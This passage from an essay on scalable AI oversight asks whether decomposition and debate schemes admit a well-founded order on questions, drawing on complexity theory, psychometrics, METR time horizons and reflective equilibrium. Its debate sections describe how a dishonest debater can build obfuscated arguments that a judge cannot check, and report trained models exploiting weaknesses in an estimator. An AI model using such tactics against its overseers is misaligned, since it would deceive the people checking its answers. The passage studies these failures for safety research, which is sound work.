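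This decomposition follows a valid order. Each range is half the size of the one before, the depth is manageable, and anyone with a computer can check the claim at the bottom. The order guarantees that the debate ends, but it doesn't help Bob find the false claim.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. Their main evidence comes from debates between people about physics, such as what happens to a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. The debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Honest arguments could look much the same. Two of them had around 30 claims each when less than half written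 out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a claim at the bottom to favour the honest side.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions that the debaters could have written out and had checked in full. This falls far short of PSPACE. The debates also had no built-in order, so a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question. Barnes and Christiano therefore deducted part of a debater's score for choosing where to go next.

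One response is to require the full argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives guarantees for debaters with limited computing power, provided they write out every step in a form that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

### Guessing where the error is

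*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Her score depends on how far off Bob was.

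Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges. Bob knows that one of them contains the smaller factor but not which one, so he gives each a 10 per cent chance. Alice doesn't know which one it is either. If she picks a range and says that 10 per cent is too high, she will probably be right, but Bob will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten more, he will probably be off by only 1 point on each. His large error is on the range that contains the factor. Alice can hide that error from Bob, but she gains little unless she can find it herself.

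The same method lets Bob doubt a true argument that has many steps, so an honest Alice needs an argument that still holds when Bob doubts a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if the parent's answer has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each subanswer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. At least 15 of the 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is 4. If only 46 of the 90 studies were favourable, one error would be enough, and ρ would be 46. A proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100.

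The main theorem guarantees that an honest Alice can win if she has a stable decomposition into questions she can answer. It also guarantees that a dishonest Alice can't gain much on average, even with an unstable decomposition, if Bob has somewhat more computing power than she does. The method therefore errs towards rejecting true arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and keeping debate for messier evidence. The upper bound on the computation Bob needs grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so the guarantee is useful only for splits into a few subclaims, far fewer than 90. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision corrects this by using the overall probability of each subclaim.

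*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced this with a simpler procedure for the same class of problems. Alice answers each subquestion. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers, and she loses at once if it is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a subquestion at random, with probabilities he can calculate without knowing any of the answers. Suppose Alice says 60 of the 90 studies are favourable, when no more than half are. At least 15 of those 60 claims are then false, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one.

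After d levels, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. With five levels like this one, the full tree would have about 5.9 billion leaves, but Bob's chance would be at least 1 in 1,024, so over 5,000 repeated debates he would catch a lie more than 99 per cent of the time. Honesty is Alice's best strategy on every question, whatever Bob does, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no method that can consult human judgement only by asking questions can use far fewer than ρ<sup>d</sup> queries.

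The number ρ<sup>d</sup> is a better measure of the computation a decomposition needs than depth alone. When Alice splits each range in half in her argument about RSA-2048, ρ is only 2, but with about 1,000 levels, ρ<sup>d</sup> is roughly 10<sup>300</sup>. However, ρ<sup>d</sup> describes a decomposition and does not rank the questions in it. Two ways of breaking down the same question can have very different values of ρ<sup>d</sup>.

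Real systems may not learn these strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover-estimator game, and the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no information. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove that in some cases opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also prove that a few errors by the judge can cause many more errors in what the debaters learn.

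### Which requirements these orders meet

Ko's orders meet the first of the five requirements by definition, since they allow no endless descent. They can meet the second, because anyone can count the unassigned variables in a formula without solving it. They meet the third and fourth for satisfiability, because fixing a variable always leaves fewer to assign, and a formula with no variables left can be evaluated directly. They may not meet these two for factoring. They meet the fifth only in part, because the whole tree of subquestions can be enormous even when each chain of subquestions is short.

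Instance complexity and Kt are whole numbers, or can be rounded to whole numbers with each drop having a minimum size, so they too rule out endless descent. But they fail the second requirement, which is the reason to want an order. They also put some very hard questions near the bottom, where a decomposer would be expected to answer them directly.

The successful examples all include a quantity in the question itself, such as the number of variables left to fix, the size of a range or the step a program has reached. A family could turn "Should we move house?" into a satisfiability problem by writing down exact conditions for a good move, and the order would then apply. But deciding on those conditions is most of the work, and the order doesn't help break that part down.

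## Ordering questions by how hard they are for a person or model

When people call one question smaller than another, they often mean that it is easier. We can rank single questions by how hard each one is for a particular solver, meaning a person or model with certain knowledge, skills and tools. For example, we could define a question's difficulty as the number of minutes the solver would need, working alone, to have a 90 per cent chance of getting it right. Complexity classes, by contrast, can't rank single questions.

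Ordering questions by difficulty gives sensible results where other orders failed. "Why did Rome fall?" is harder for almost anyone than counting the e's in a paragraph, although it has fewer words. Looking up how much salt dissolves in a litre of water takes less time than finding out whether salt or sugar dissolves better, even though knowing which dissolves better doesn't tell you either amount. If we measure difficulty in whole minutes, a chain of ever easier questions must also end.

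However, somebody has to estimate in advance how many minutes a question will take, and the number depends on the solver. A pharmacist may need one minute for a question about doses and an hour for a question about tax, while an accountant may need the reverse.

### Levels of explanation

Rafael Harth, the commenter who described HCH as a family of schemes, has published a formal model of difficulty for a single person, h. The model consists of the statements h could consider and a function d, which gives each statement a positive number for how hard h would find it to verify. A statement can be easy to understand but hard to verify, such as "There are infinitely many primes" for someone who doesn't know a proof.

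An explanation of a statement s is a list of other statements followed by the statement "these together imply s", which Harth calls an implication statement. The implication statement serves as the combining step and, like any other statement, has its own difficulty.

Harth scales the numbers so that h can directly verify any statement with a difficulty of 1 or less. These statements make up level 0. Level 1 adds every statement that has an explanation using only level 0 statements, including the implication statement. Level 2 adds every statement that has an explanation using only statements from levels 0 and 1, and so on.

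Harth then proves that an idealised debate can establish exactly the answers that appear at some level. In this debate, one perfect debater explains the answer, and a perfect opponent picks any statement in the explanation. The first debater then explains that statement, and so on until h has to verify one. If the answer is at level 3, the first debater can explain it using statements from level 2 or below. Each statement the opponent picks can therefore be at a lower level than the last, so after at most three rounds they reach one that h can verify. Conversely, if the first debater can always finish within three rounds, working up from the final statements shows that the answer is at level 3 or below.

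Harth's levels form a well-founded order because the lowest level at which a statement appears is a whole number. This order can disagree with the order by difficulty, d. Suppose s has difficulty 5, and its only explanation relies on t, which has difficulty 8. If t follows easily from two statements of difficulty 1, then t is at level 1 and s is at level 2. The step from s to t lowers the level but raises the difficulty, so only the order by level allows it. Mathematicians take steps like this when they prove a special case by first proving a more general theorem.

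To find a statement's level, though, you have to find its explanations, which is most of the work of answering the question. HCH has to do this without knowing the answer in advance. One of Harth's exercises asks for a case where an answer has many possible explanations, only one is easy, and the person can look at just a hundred, chosen at random. If there are 10,000 explanations, the person has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the easy one, even though the answer is only at level 1.

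### When combining is as hard as the original question

A rule about subquestions can miss the difficulty of getting from their answers to the conclusion, which Harth's implication statements make explicit. Suppose a family asks whether to move house, and "we should move" has a difficulty of 8. They ask about the rent, the journey to work and the local school, and verifying each answer has a difficulty of 0.5. The implication statement "given these three facts, we should move" still has a difficulty of 8, because the facts weren't what made the decision hard.

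They could try to break down the combining step by asking a fourth question, such as whether the new flat is quiet. That answer also has a difficulty of 0.5, but the remaining step, "given these four facts, we should move", still has a difficulty of 8. A supervisor who checked only the subquestions would see a drop from 8 to 0.5 every time and approve them all. The supervisor would also have to approve "what is 1 + 1?", which is much easier than the original question but doesn't help answer it.

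By contrast, splitting 351 times 5019 into three products leaves an easy combining step, because adding 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019 is much easier than multiplying 351 by 5019. The proof that a decomposer's answers are all right assumed that the decomposer gets a question right whenever the subanswers are right. That assumption is reasonable for the multiplication but not for the family.

We can fix the rule by also requiring the combining step to be easier than the parent question, but the difficulty of that step may depend on the subanswers. If the new rent is more than the family earns, they can decide at once. If it is slightly higher and the school is slightly better, they may argue for weeks. A supervisor can't tell which case applies until the subquestions are answered.

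Harth later argued that some questions are so hard that a person with an hour can't combine the subanswers, even if every subanswer is perfect. Harth reasons that people ask better questions as they come to understand a problem, so each answer adds to their understanding in proportion to what they already understand. If each answer adds 10 per cent, ten answers multiply a person's understanding by 2.6, and a hundred multiply it by nearly 14,000. Someone who thinks for years can ask thousands of questions, but a copy with one hour can ask only a few. Harth supports this growth rule with introspection and invented examples, so the numbers are only illustrative. If the rule is even roughly right, adding more levels below a copy won't help, because the copy can still learn from only a few answers in its hour.

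### How much people can combine at once

Psychologists have tried to measure how much information people can combine in one step of thinking. Graeme Halford defines a step's relational complexity as the number of variables a person has to relate at once. "Ann is taller than Ben" relates two variables, "2 + 3 = 5" relates three, and "2 is to 3 as 6 is to 9" relates four. People can reduce the complexity by splitting a step into smaller ones, or by treating several variables as one, as when a driver thinks about speed instead of distance and time.

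In a 2005 experiment, Halford and three colleagues used questions that are hard to split into steps. They showed people graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, how much people prefer fresh cake to frozen cake may depend on the flavour, and the effect of flavour may depend on whether the cake has icing. People were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can handle about four variables at most.

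Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed, has a similar measure called element interactivity. It counts the elements that a learner must keep in mind together because they affect each other. A student can learn foreign words one at a time, so even a long vocabulary list has low interactivity. Putting the words of a sentence in the right order has higher interactivity because the student has to consider several words at once.

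Both measures are whole numbers, and they could be used to limit the size of the combining step. If a person can relate only about four variables at once, a step that needs seven subanswers together is probably too hard, unless some of them can be merged first. But what counts as one variable depends on the person. A child may see six letters where a fluent reader sees one word. Two questions with the same relational complexity can also differ greatly in difficulty if one needs facts that the person doesn't have.

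### Telling a subproblem from an hour's progress

You may make progress on a problem by thinking about it for an hour without solving any particular subproblem. Harth proposed that the difference between this and solving a subproblem is the length of the solution, counting only the information that matters for the whole problem. Someone who thinks about a chess position for an hour may have many half-formed ideas that are hard to summarise. Someone who works out whether to move the bishop to a certain square may only need to report that the move is terrible, and the reasoning behind that verdict can then be ignored.

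Harth compares this to a 900,000-line program that splits neatly into three parts, each with its own team. Each team needs to know its own 300,000 lines and a short description of how its part connects to the others.

A commenter objected that subproblems can have long solutions that are easy to combine. For example, you might calculate two long strings of 0s and 1s, then compare them position by position. Harth replied that the final answer is just as long here, and that one could split the strings into halves instead, but was unsure whether the proposal still worked.

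Short answers don't give us an order on questions, because a yes-or-no question has a very short answer however hard it is. Short answers can also be hard to combine, as with the family's three facts, each of which fits in a few words.

The commenter suggested judging a decomposition by the total effort of solving the problem that way. Psychologists have tested a similar idea. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people choose subgoals that save planning effort without making the result much worse. Someone walking from work to the post office might first head for a familiar café, because both halves of the route are then easy to plan. If every junction offers three new streets, there are 729 possible routes of six streets, but planning two three-street halves separately means considering only 27 routes for each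 half, or 54 in total.

The researchers tested this on 806 people, using 30 networks of eight places each. Participants first made 30 trips through a network, seeing only the connections from the place they were in, with occasional looks at the whole map. They then said which place they would visit on the way from one point to another. A model that included the effort of a step-by-step search predicted their choices better than two theories that left out planning effort. The simple rule of choosing places that lie on many of the shortest paths predicted them even better. People may use something like this rule as a shortcut, since calculating the planning effort would itself take work.

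The value of a subgoal also depended on the solver. In a simulation on a grid, a halfway point sped up two systematic search methods but slowed down a solver that moved at random. The random solver would often have reached the goal without passing through the halfway point, so having to find that point first wasted time.

If answering the subquestions and combining the answers takes less effort in total than answering the parent directly, then each of these steps must take less effort than the parent. So any decomposition that saves effort follows the order by difficulty. But HCH is meant to fit each copy's share of the work into 15 minutes, not to save effort, and it takes far more hours than one person would. In the navigation experiment, there was almost nothing to combine, because two planned routes that meet at the café already make a complete route.

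### Estimating difficulty from right and wrong answers

Test designers estimate a question's difficulty from how many people get it right, using a family of models called item response theory. In the simplest version, which is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, each solver has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

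P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>)

A solver with ability 1 has a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1. On a question of difficulty 2, ability minus difficulty (θ − b) is −1, so the chance is 1/(1 + e), or about 27 per cent.

If Rasch's formula held for all questions and solvers, a question with a lower difficulty b would be easier for every solver. The order of questions would then be the same for all solvers, and only the point at which to stop splitting would differ.

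Other versions multiply θ − b by a number a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong solvers from weak ones. The order can then depend on the solver. Suppose two questions both have difficulty 0, but a is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. A solver with ability −2 has a 2 per cent chance of answering the first correctly and a 27 per cent chance on the second. For a solver with ability 2, the chances are 98 and 73 per cent, so the first question is harder for the weaker solver but easier for the stronger one.

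Either way, you need many solvers' answers to a question before you can estimate b. That works for an exam that thousands of people take, but a subquestion may come up only once.

### Using the time people take

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people need for a task that METR predicts the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the calculation fits a curve similar to Rasch's to the model's results, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

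METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons on software and research tasks had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

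It is natural to order questions by how long they take a person, because when a person does the parts of a job one after another, each part takes less time than the whole. But human time is only a rough guide to how hard a question is for a model. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that models fail at some simple spatial puzzles that people solve very quickly, and quickly do other tasks that would take people extremely long.

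Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to estimate how the difficulty of a task for AI varies with the time it takes a person, based on results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They didn't assume that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It mostly did, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. If a decomposer splits a 25-minute task into five-minute tasks, each part is smaller in human time but may be no easier for the model.

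The human times are uncertain too. METR's method uses the average time of the people who succeeded, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes that highly skilled people can be far faster than average employees. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that including failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These errors barely affect how fast the horizons double, but they matter more for ordering questions, because a subquestion and its parent may differ by less than a factor of 2.

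### Predicting difficulty before anyone answers

To approve a subquestion in advance, a supervisor needs an estimate of its difficulty that doesn't depend on anyone attempting it. *BRIDGE* (2026) infers a task's difficulty from how well models do on it, then uses that to estimate how long a person would take, without a new study of people. This is useful for comparing benchmarks, but the models have to attempt the task first.

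Another approach is to ask a language model how hard a question looks. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tried this with questions from a large reading and writing test, whose difficulty levels were known from test-takers' results. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.578 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. All the models were poor at recognising hard questions. The more advanced GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were, perhaps because they were easy for it.

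*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) uses the term "curse of knowledge" for the possibility that questions that are hard for people are trivial for machines. For a supervisor, underestimating difficulty is worse than overestimating it, because the supervisor then approves subquestions that are too hard for the people who receive them.

Researchers can also have models take a test in place of students. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), earlier studies found that models preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but agreement varies widely between subjects and tests. The models' pass rates also differ systematically from people's, and smaller models sometimes match people better than larger ones. Ordering questions requires only their ranking, so wrong pass rates matter less here than in exam design.

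A supervisor could allow for rough estimates by requiring each subquestion's estimated difficulty to be much lower than its parent's. Suppose every estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true difficulty. If a subquestion's estimate is less than a ninth of its parent's, the subquestion is easier even if its own estimate is three times too low and its parent's is three times too high. Starting from a question estimated to take 27 hours, this rule allows subquestions of just under three hours, then 20 minutes, then about two minutes. But it forbids splitting a question into two or three equal parts, which is often the most natural way to divide it.

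### Judging critiques of critiques

Reviewing an argument is often easier than producing one, so reviewing a review might be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether each further level of review is easier than the one before.

The researchers gave 32 people multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams in five subjects. Some people answered the questions directly. Others saw two such answers, with the reasoning behind them, then wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, people saw the two answers and two critiques and did the same. In two of the five subjects, there was a third level of critique. The researchers then repeated the exercise on harder questions, with answers and critiques written by a smaller and a larger version of the language model Qwen2.5. The table gives the percentage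 of questions that people got right.

| Questions and earlier work | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, by people | 49 | 58 | 61 | 67 |
| Maths, by people | 66 | 83 | 91 | 94 |
| Harder maths, by smaller model | 44 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
| Harder maths, by larger model | 44 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| Harder English, by smaller model | 34 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
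| Harder English, by larger model | 34 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

Accuracy rose at every level when the work was by other people. People also grew more confident, and the time per question fell from 18 to 14 minutes in English and stayed at about 14 or 15 minutes in maths. Wen and colleagues conclude that critique keeps getting easier.

But a critic at the third level benefits from much more work than someone who answers alone. To allow for this, the study compared the critics with a majority vote among direct answers that took about the same total effort. In maths the vote got 86 per cent right, so most of the improvement from 66 to 94 per cent came from the extra work. In English the vote got only 57 per cent, so critique accounted for most of the gain. Each subject had only 64 questions, and in maths the third level beat the second by just two.

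When the work came from models, the third level was worse than the second in three of the four settings. Two small models that critiqued their own answers also gained little from the extra levels. When Gemma 2 9B saw one right answer and one wrong one, it reached the right answer in its first critique only 42 per cent of the time. Much stronger models now exist, so this is weak evidence of what AI critics can do today.

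Even the encouraging results don't establish an order on questions. At every level, people were answering the original exam question, with more notes each time. This shows that notes can make a question easier, but not that each level poses a smaller question. In English, people also couldn't answer reliably at any level, and at the third they still took 14 minutes and were wrong a third of the time.

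### When the solver improves

Any order based on a solver's abilities changes when the solver does. For example, if the length of tasks that models can do doubled every four months, models would go from two-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks in a year. Many questions that need splitting today would then become primitive.

This is harmless if every question gets easier by the same factor, because the order stays the same. But models improve unevenly. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and maths, where computers can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is unclear or slow to confirm. In METR's latest tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Weighing subanswers often takes this kind of judgement, so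 combining them may become the hardest part of a decomposition even as models get better at the subquestions.

Uneven improvement can also bring back loops. Suppose question A would take a model 60 minutes and question B would take it 20, so a decomposer may ask B as a subquestion of A. Before the model has answered B, an update reduces A to 5 minutes and B to 10. A is now smaller than B, so the decomposer may ask A as a subquestion of B. Each subquestion was smaller than its parent when it was asked, but A and B now depend on each other.

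A supervisor can prevent this by keeping the scores fixed throughout the decomposition. Iterated amplification can update them between rounds, which is useful because each round should use questions slightly harder than those the model has already learned. If people and models share the work, the supervisor must also choose whether to score difficulty for people or for the model. Scoring for the model may leave people with questions they can't answer, while scoring for people may lead to splitting questions the model could have answered whole.

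## Ethical questions that depend on one another

A practical question can turn into an ethical one after very few steps, as it does when Christiano and colleagues break down the comparison of two public transport designs.

### From building costs to the value of the future

One part of that comparison is total cost. This depends on construction, maintenance and non-monetary costs (such as disruption and changes to the landscape), and on how to trade off costs now against costs later. That trade-off depends on the cost of borrowing, on what the city's money would earn elsewhere, and on "our intrinsic time preferences", meaning how much more we care about something just because it happens sooner.

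These preferences can determine the outcome of a comparison. Suppose one design costs €1 billion to build and €20 million a year to maintain, while another costs €700 million and €40 million a year. Over 50 years, the first costs €2 billion and the second €2.7 billion. But if we care less about later costs, we may discount them. At a rate of 3 per cent, we divide each cost by 1.03 for every year of delay, and the first design is still about €215 million cheaper. At 7 per cent, the second is about €24 million cheaper. They cost the same at about 6.4 per cent.

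The question of how much to care about the future also matters for pensions, climate policy and every other long-term project, so it looks at least as hard as choosing between two designs. Ordering questions by what their answers settle doesn't make it smaller, since knowing which design is better doesn't tell you the right discount rate. If we order questions by amount of text, it is smaller, because you can think about it without reading the designs, but that doesn't make it easier.

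The city could ask only whether the rate should be above 6.4 per cent. But once the person knows all the other costs, answering either this question or "Which design is cheaper?" also answers the other, so neither is smaller.

The branch meets the short-descent requirement, since time preferences are only three steps below the original question. It also ends, but only because Christiano and colleagues list no further subquestions there. They name no order that would stop a decomposer from adding more, so a supervisor has nothing to check. Ranking questions of value above questions of cost would forbid the subquestion that determines the answer.

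Whether anyone can answer the last question directly depends on what it means. A survey could measure how much the citizens care about people who will ride the trams in 50 years, but not how much they ought to care. The council could vote on a rate and use it for every project, which would make the question primitive, but the vote wouldn't show that the rate was right.

None of this is a problem for Christiano and colleagues, who require only that subanswers help "at all". Even a rough discount rate may improve the comparison. They also hope that the model will learn value judgements like this one while it learns to make sophisticated decisions. This is a reasonable defence of a training method that takes one step of decomposition at a time, but it doesn't provide a well-founded order on questions.

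A person who wanted to break the question down further would probably think about examples, such as whether it is fair to save money on a tram line today if people in 50 years will pay twice as much for repairs. This example is very close to the original question.

### Principles that wait on cases

Moral philosophers often reason back and forth like this between general principles and particular cases. Nelson Goodman described a similar process for rules of logic, as "mutual adjustments between rules and accepted inferences", and John Rawls developed it for ethics and called it reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. You start with considered judgements, the ones you make when you are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain. You then look for principles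 that explain them. If a principle and a judgement conflict, you may revise either. You reach equilibrium when your principles and judgements agree.

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for coffee, and on the way you find a stranger hurt in an accident. Should you break your promise to help? Reflective equilibrium suggests an argument that no order can cover this question:

1. To know whether to break the promise, you need to know which principles about promises and helping are right.
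2. To know whether a principle is right, you need to know whether it gives the right verdicts in cases like this one.
3. If every subquestion is smaller than its parent, the question about the principle must therefore be smaller than the question about the case, and the question about the case must be smaller than the question about the principle.
4. No well-founded order allows both.

Testing the principle on a different case doesn't avoid the problem. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagines that keeping a promise would do one person 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would do someone else 1,001. He thinks such a small gain wouldn't justify breaking the promise, which counts against the principle "Always do whatever does the most good". But if you also need to know the right principles before you can judge this new case, adding it only makes the loop longer.

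Philosophers who use the method have tried to rule out some circles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who judges that nobody should be very badly off, and who uses this judgement to support both a principle of justice and a theory that nobody is responsible for their choices. If this person then uses the theory to support the principle, the theory adds no support that the judgement hadn't already given. Norman Daniels therefore proposed that background theories must rest on different judgements from those that support the principles. His rule still allows the loop between principles and judgements, because the method consists of adjusting them to each other.

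### Starting points and Ross's list of duties

Foundationalists hold that we can know some things without support from other beliefs. If some moral questions have such answers, those questions are primitive, and at least one of the argument's first two premises is false.

Ross's theory works like a decomposition in two stages. You first ask which duties apply to what you might do. Ross's list, which he doesn't claim is complete, includes keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving yourself and not harming others. Ross calls these prima facie duties, meaning that each would settle what you should do if no other duty conflicted with it. You then ask which of the duties that apply is most pressing. In the coffee case, you have a duty to keep your promise and a duty to help, and helping is more pressing. The promise still counts for something,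 so you should make it up to your friend afterwards.

Ross also explains how we learn the principles without circular reasoning. We first see that keeping a particular promise is prima facie right, then that keeping any promise is, much as we learn that two and two make four by counting matches. Only after that do we judge what to do overall. We could therefore give rank 0 to questions about whether a feature counts in favour of a particular act, rank 1 to questions about whether that feature always counts, and rank 2 to questions about whether an act is right overall. This order allows no endless descent, anyone can check it from the form of the question, and it is only two steps deep.

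It is less clear that people can answer the lowest questions reliably. Ross admits that he has no proof to offer a reader who doubts that promises create obligations, and can only ask that reader to think again. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a study in which the order and wording of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and reflection didn't reduce the effect. Rawls allowed even firm convictions to change. But if a principle can later overturn a starting judgement, the question about that judgement is no longer primitive, and the questions can again depend on each other in a loop.

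Ross's order also leaves most of the difficulty in the combining step. Ross knows of no rule for getting from the duties to the verdict. He calls the verdict a "considered opinion (it is never more)" and compares it to an opinion about how beautiful a poem is overall. Suppose you had promised to sit with a dying friend instead of to have coffee, and the stranger had only a broken wrist. The same two duties apply, so the first stage gives the same answers as before, but combining them is much harder.

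Ross considers two simpler theories that would make this step easier. In the theory he attributes to Kant, a duty to keep promises never gives way to a duty to relieve distress, so you should leave the stranger and go for coffee. Rawls's idea of lexical priority has a similar structure. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) explains that you must fully satisfy the earlier principles before the later ones apply. In the other theory, which Ross attributes to G. E. Moore, the only duty is to produce the most good, so you compare two totals and choose 1,001 over 1,000. Ross rejects both theories because they don't match what we think about such cases. He adds that under Moore's theory, too, we must rely on opinion to compare different kinds of good, such as knowledge and pleasure.

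### Revising judgements in rounds

We can also accept that principles and cases depend on each other, and treat equilibrium as a process that happens in rounds. In round 1, you judge that you should help the stranger, and that you should keep the promise when breaking it would do only one extra unit of good. In round 2, you look for a principle that fits both judgements. "Break a promise whenever that does more good" fits only the first, so you choose "Break a promise only when that does much more good". In round 3, you use this principle to judge both cases again, and your judgements stay the same.

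"Should I help the stranger?" is now a different question in each round. Each version depends only on answers from the round before, so the round number is a rank. The questions in round 1 need only a first reaction. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends this kind of process for language models because it can refine raw judgements gradually and doesn't need perfect values at the start.

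A decomposer would need to store answers and reuse them. If judging a case means consulting three principles, and testing a principle means consulting ten cases, the decomposer reaches 27,000 first reactions after six steps. If the ten cases are always the same, only ten of those reactions are distinct.

The round number shows that you can work out what you will think in round 3, but not whether you should stop there. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model in which the process always ends. A simulated person starts with some commitments and an arbitrary theory, all drawn from a fixed list of sentences. The person chooses the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. "Best" means scoring highest on a weighted sum of three things: how well the theory accounts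 for the commitments, how simple and far-reaching the theory is, and how faithful the commitments are to the original ones. The process ends, roughly, because the list allows only finitely many combinations and the score never falls.

In one set of 500 simulations with seven sentences, 95 per cent of the runs ended in a state with the highest possible score, but more than one state can have that score. In one example, the person starts by accepting five sentences. One principle implies three of them and contradicts a fourth, while a rival principle does equally well with a different three. Random choices along the way determine which principle the person ends up with. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) reached no general conclusion about how well the model performs, because the results depend so much on the number of sentences and the weights.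 *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) found that the process brings people closer to agreement without leading them all to the same view.

Real moral thinking also brings in new cases. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) simulates people who consider cases one at a time. When an intuition conflicts with a principle, they may drop the intuition, change the principle or postpone the case. To prevent infinite loops, the simulation lets them consider each case at most twice and removes any intuition about it before the second time. The process therefore ends because reconsideration is limited, not because the cases get smaller. Even simulated people who have a lot in common can end up with different principles.

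In terms of the five requirements, rounds rule out endless descent and are easy to check. They also allow helpful questions to go from cases to principles and back. But they give a unique answer only once we fix the starting judgements, the number of rounds and a way to break ties. Someone whose first reaction to the stranger is different may reach a different answer.

### Reasons that change with the situation

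Jonathan Dancy's work suggests a different problem, which would remain even if cases and principles didn't depend on each other. Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a reason for an act in one situation may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The remark's humour is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason if the remark is offensive.

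This leads to a second argument against an order:

1. To break down "Should I break my promise?", a decomposer asks whether each feature of the situation counts for or against it.
2. Whether a feature counts, and how much, depends on the other features.
3. Someone who knows about only one feature may therefore give an answer that is wrong for the whole situation.
4. Someone who knows about every feature has as much to consider as the person who asked.
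5. So either the subanswers are unreliable or the subquestions are no smaller.

Suppose a copy is given only the fact that you promised to meet your friend. It will answer that this counts in favour of going. But your friend may have got the promise by threatening you, and in one of Dancy's examples, listed in *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a promise made under duress gives you no reason to keep it. The copy's answer would then be wrong, and weighing it against the stranger's needs wouldn't correct the mistake. Another feature can also strengthen a reason, as when you are the only person around who can help.

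A decomposer could include the missing condition and ask whether a *freely given* promise counts. Dancy objects that there will always be more conditions to add, until the question describes almost the whole situation. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* replies that it is hard to think of more than three or four for any of Dancy's examples. If that is right, a short checklist would be enough for those examples: did you make the promise freely, has your friend released you from it, and did you promise to do something wrong? But a question about a city's transport plan may need more conditions than a textbook example does.

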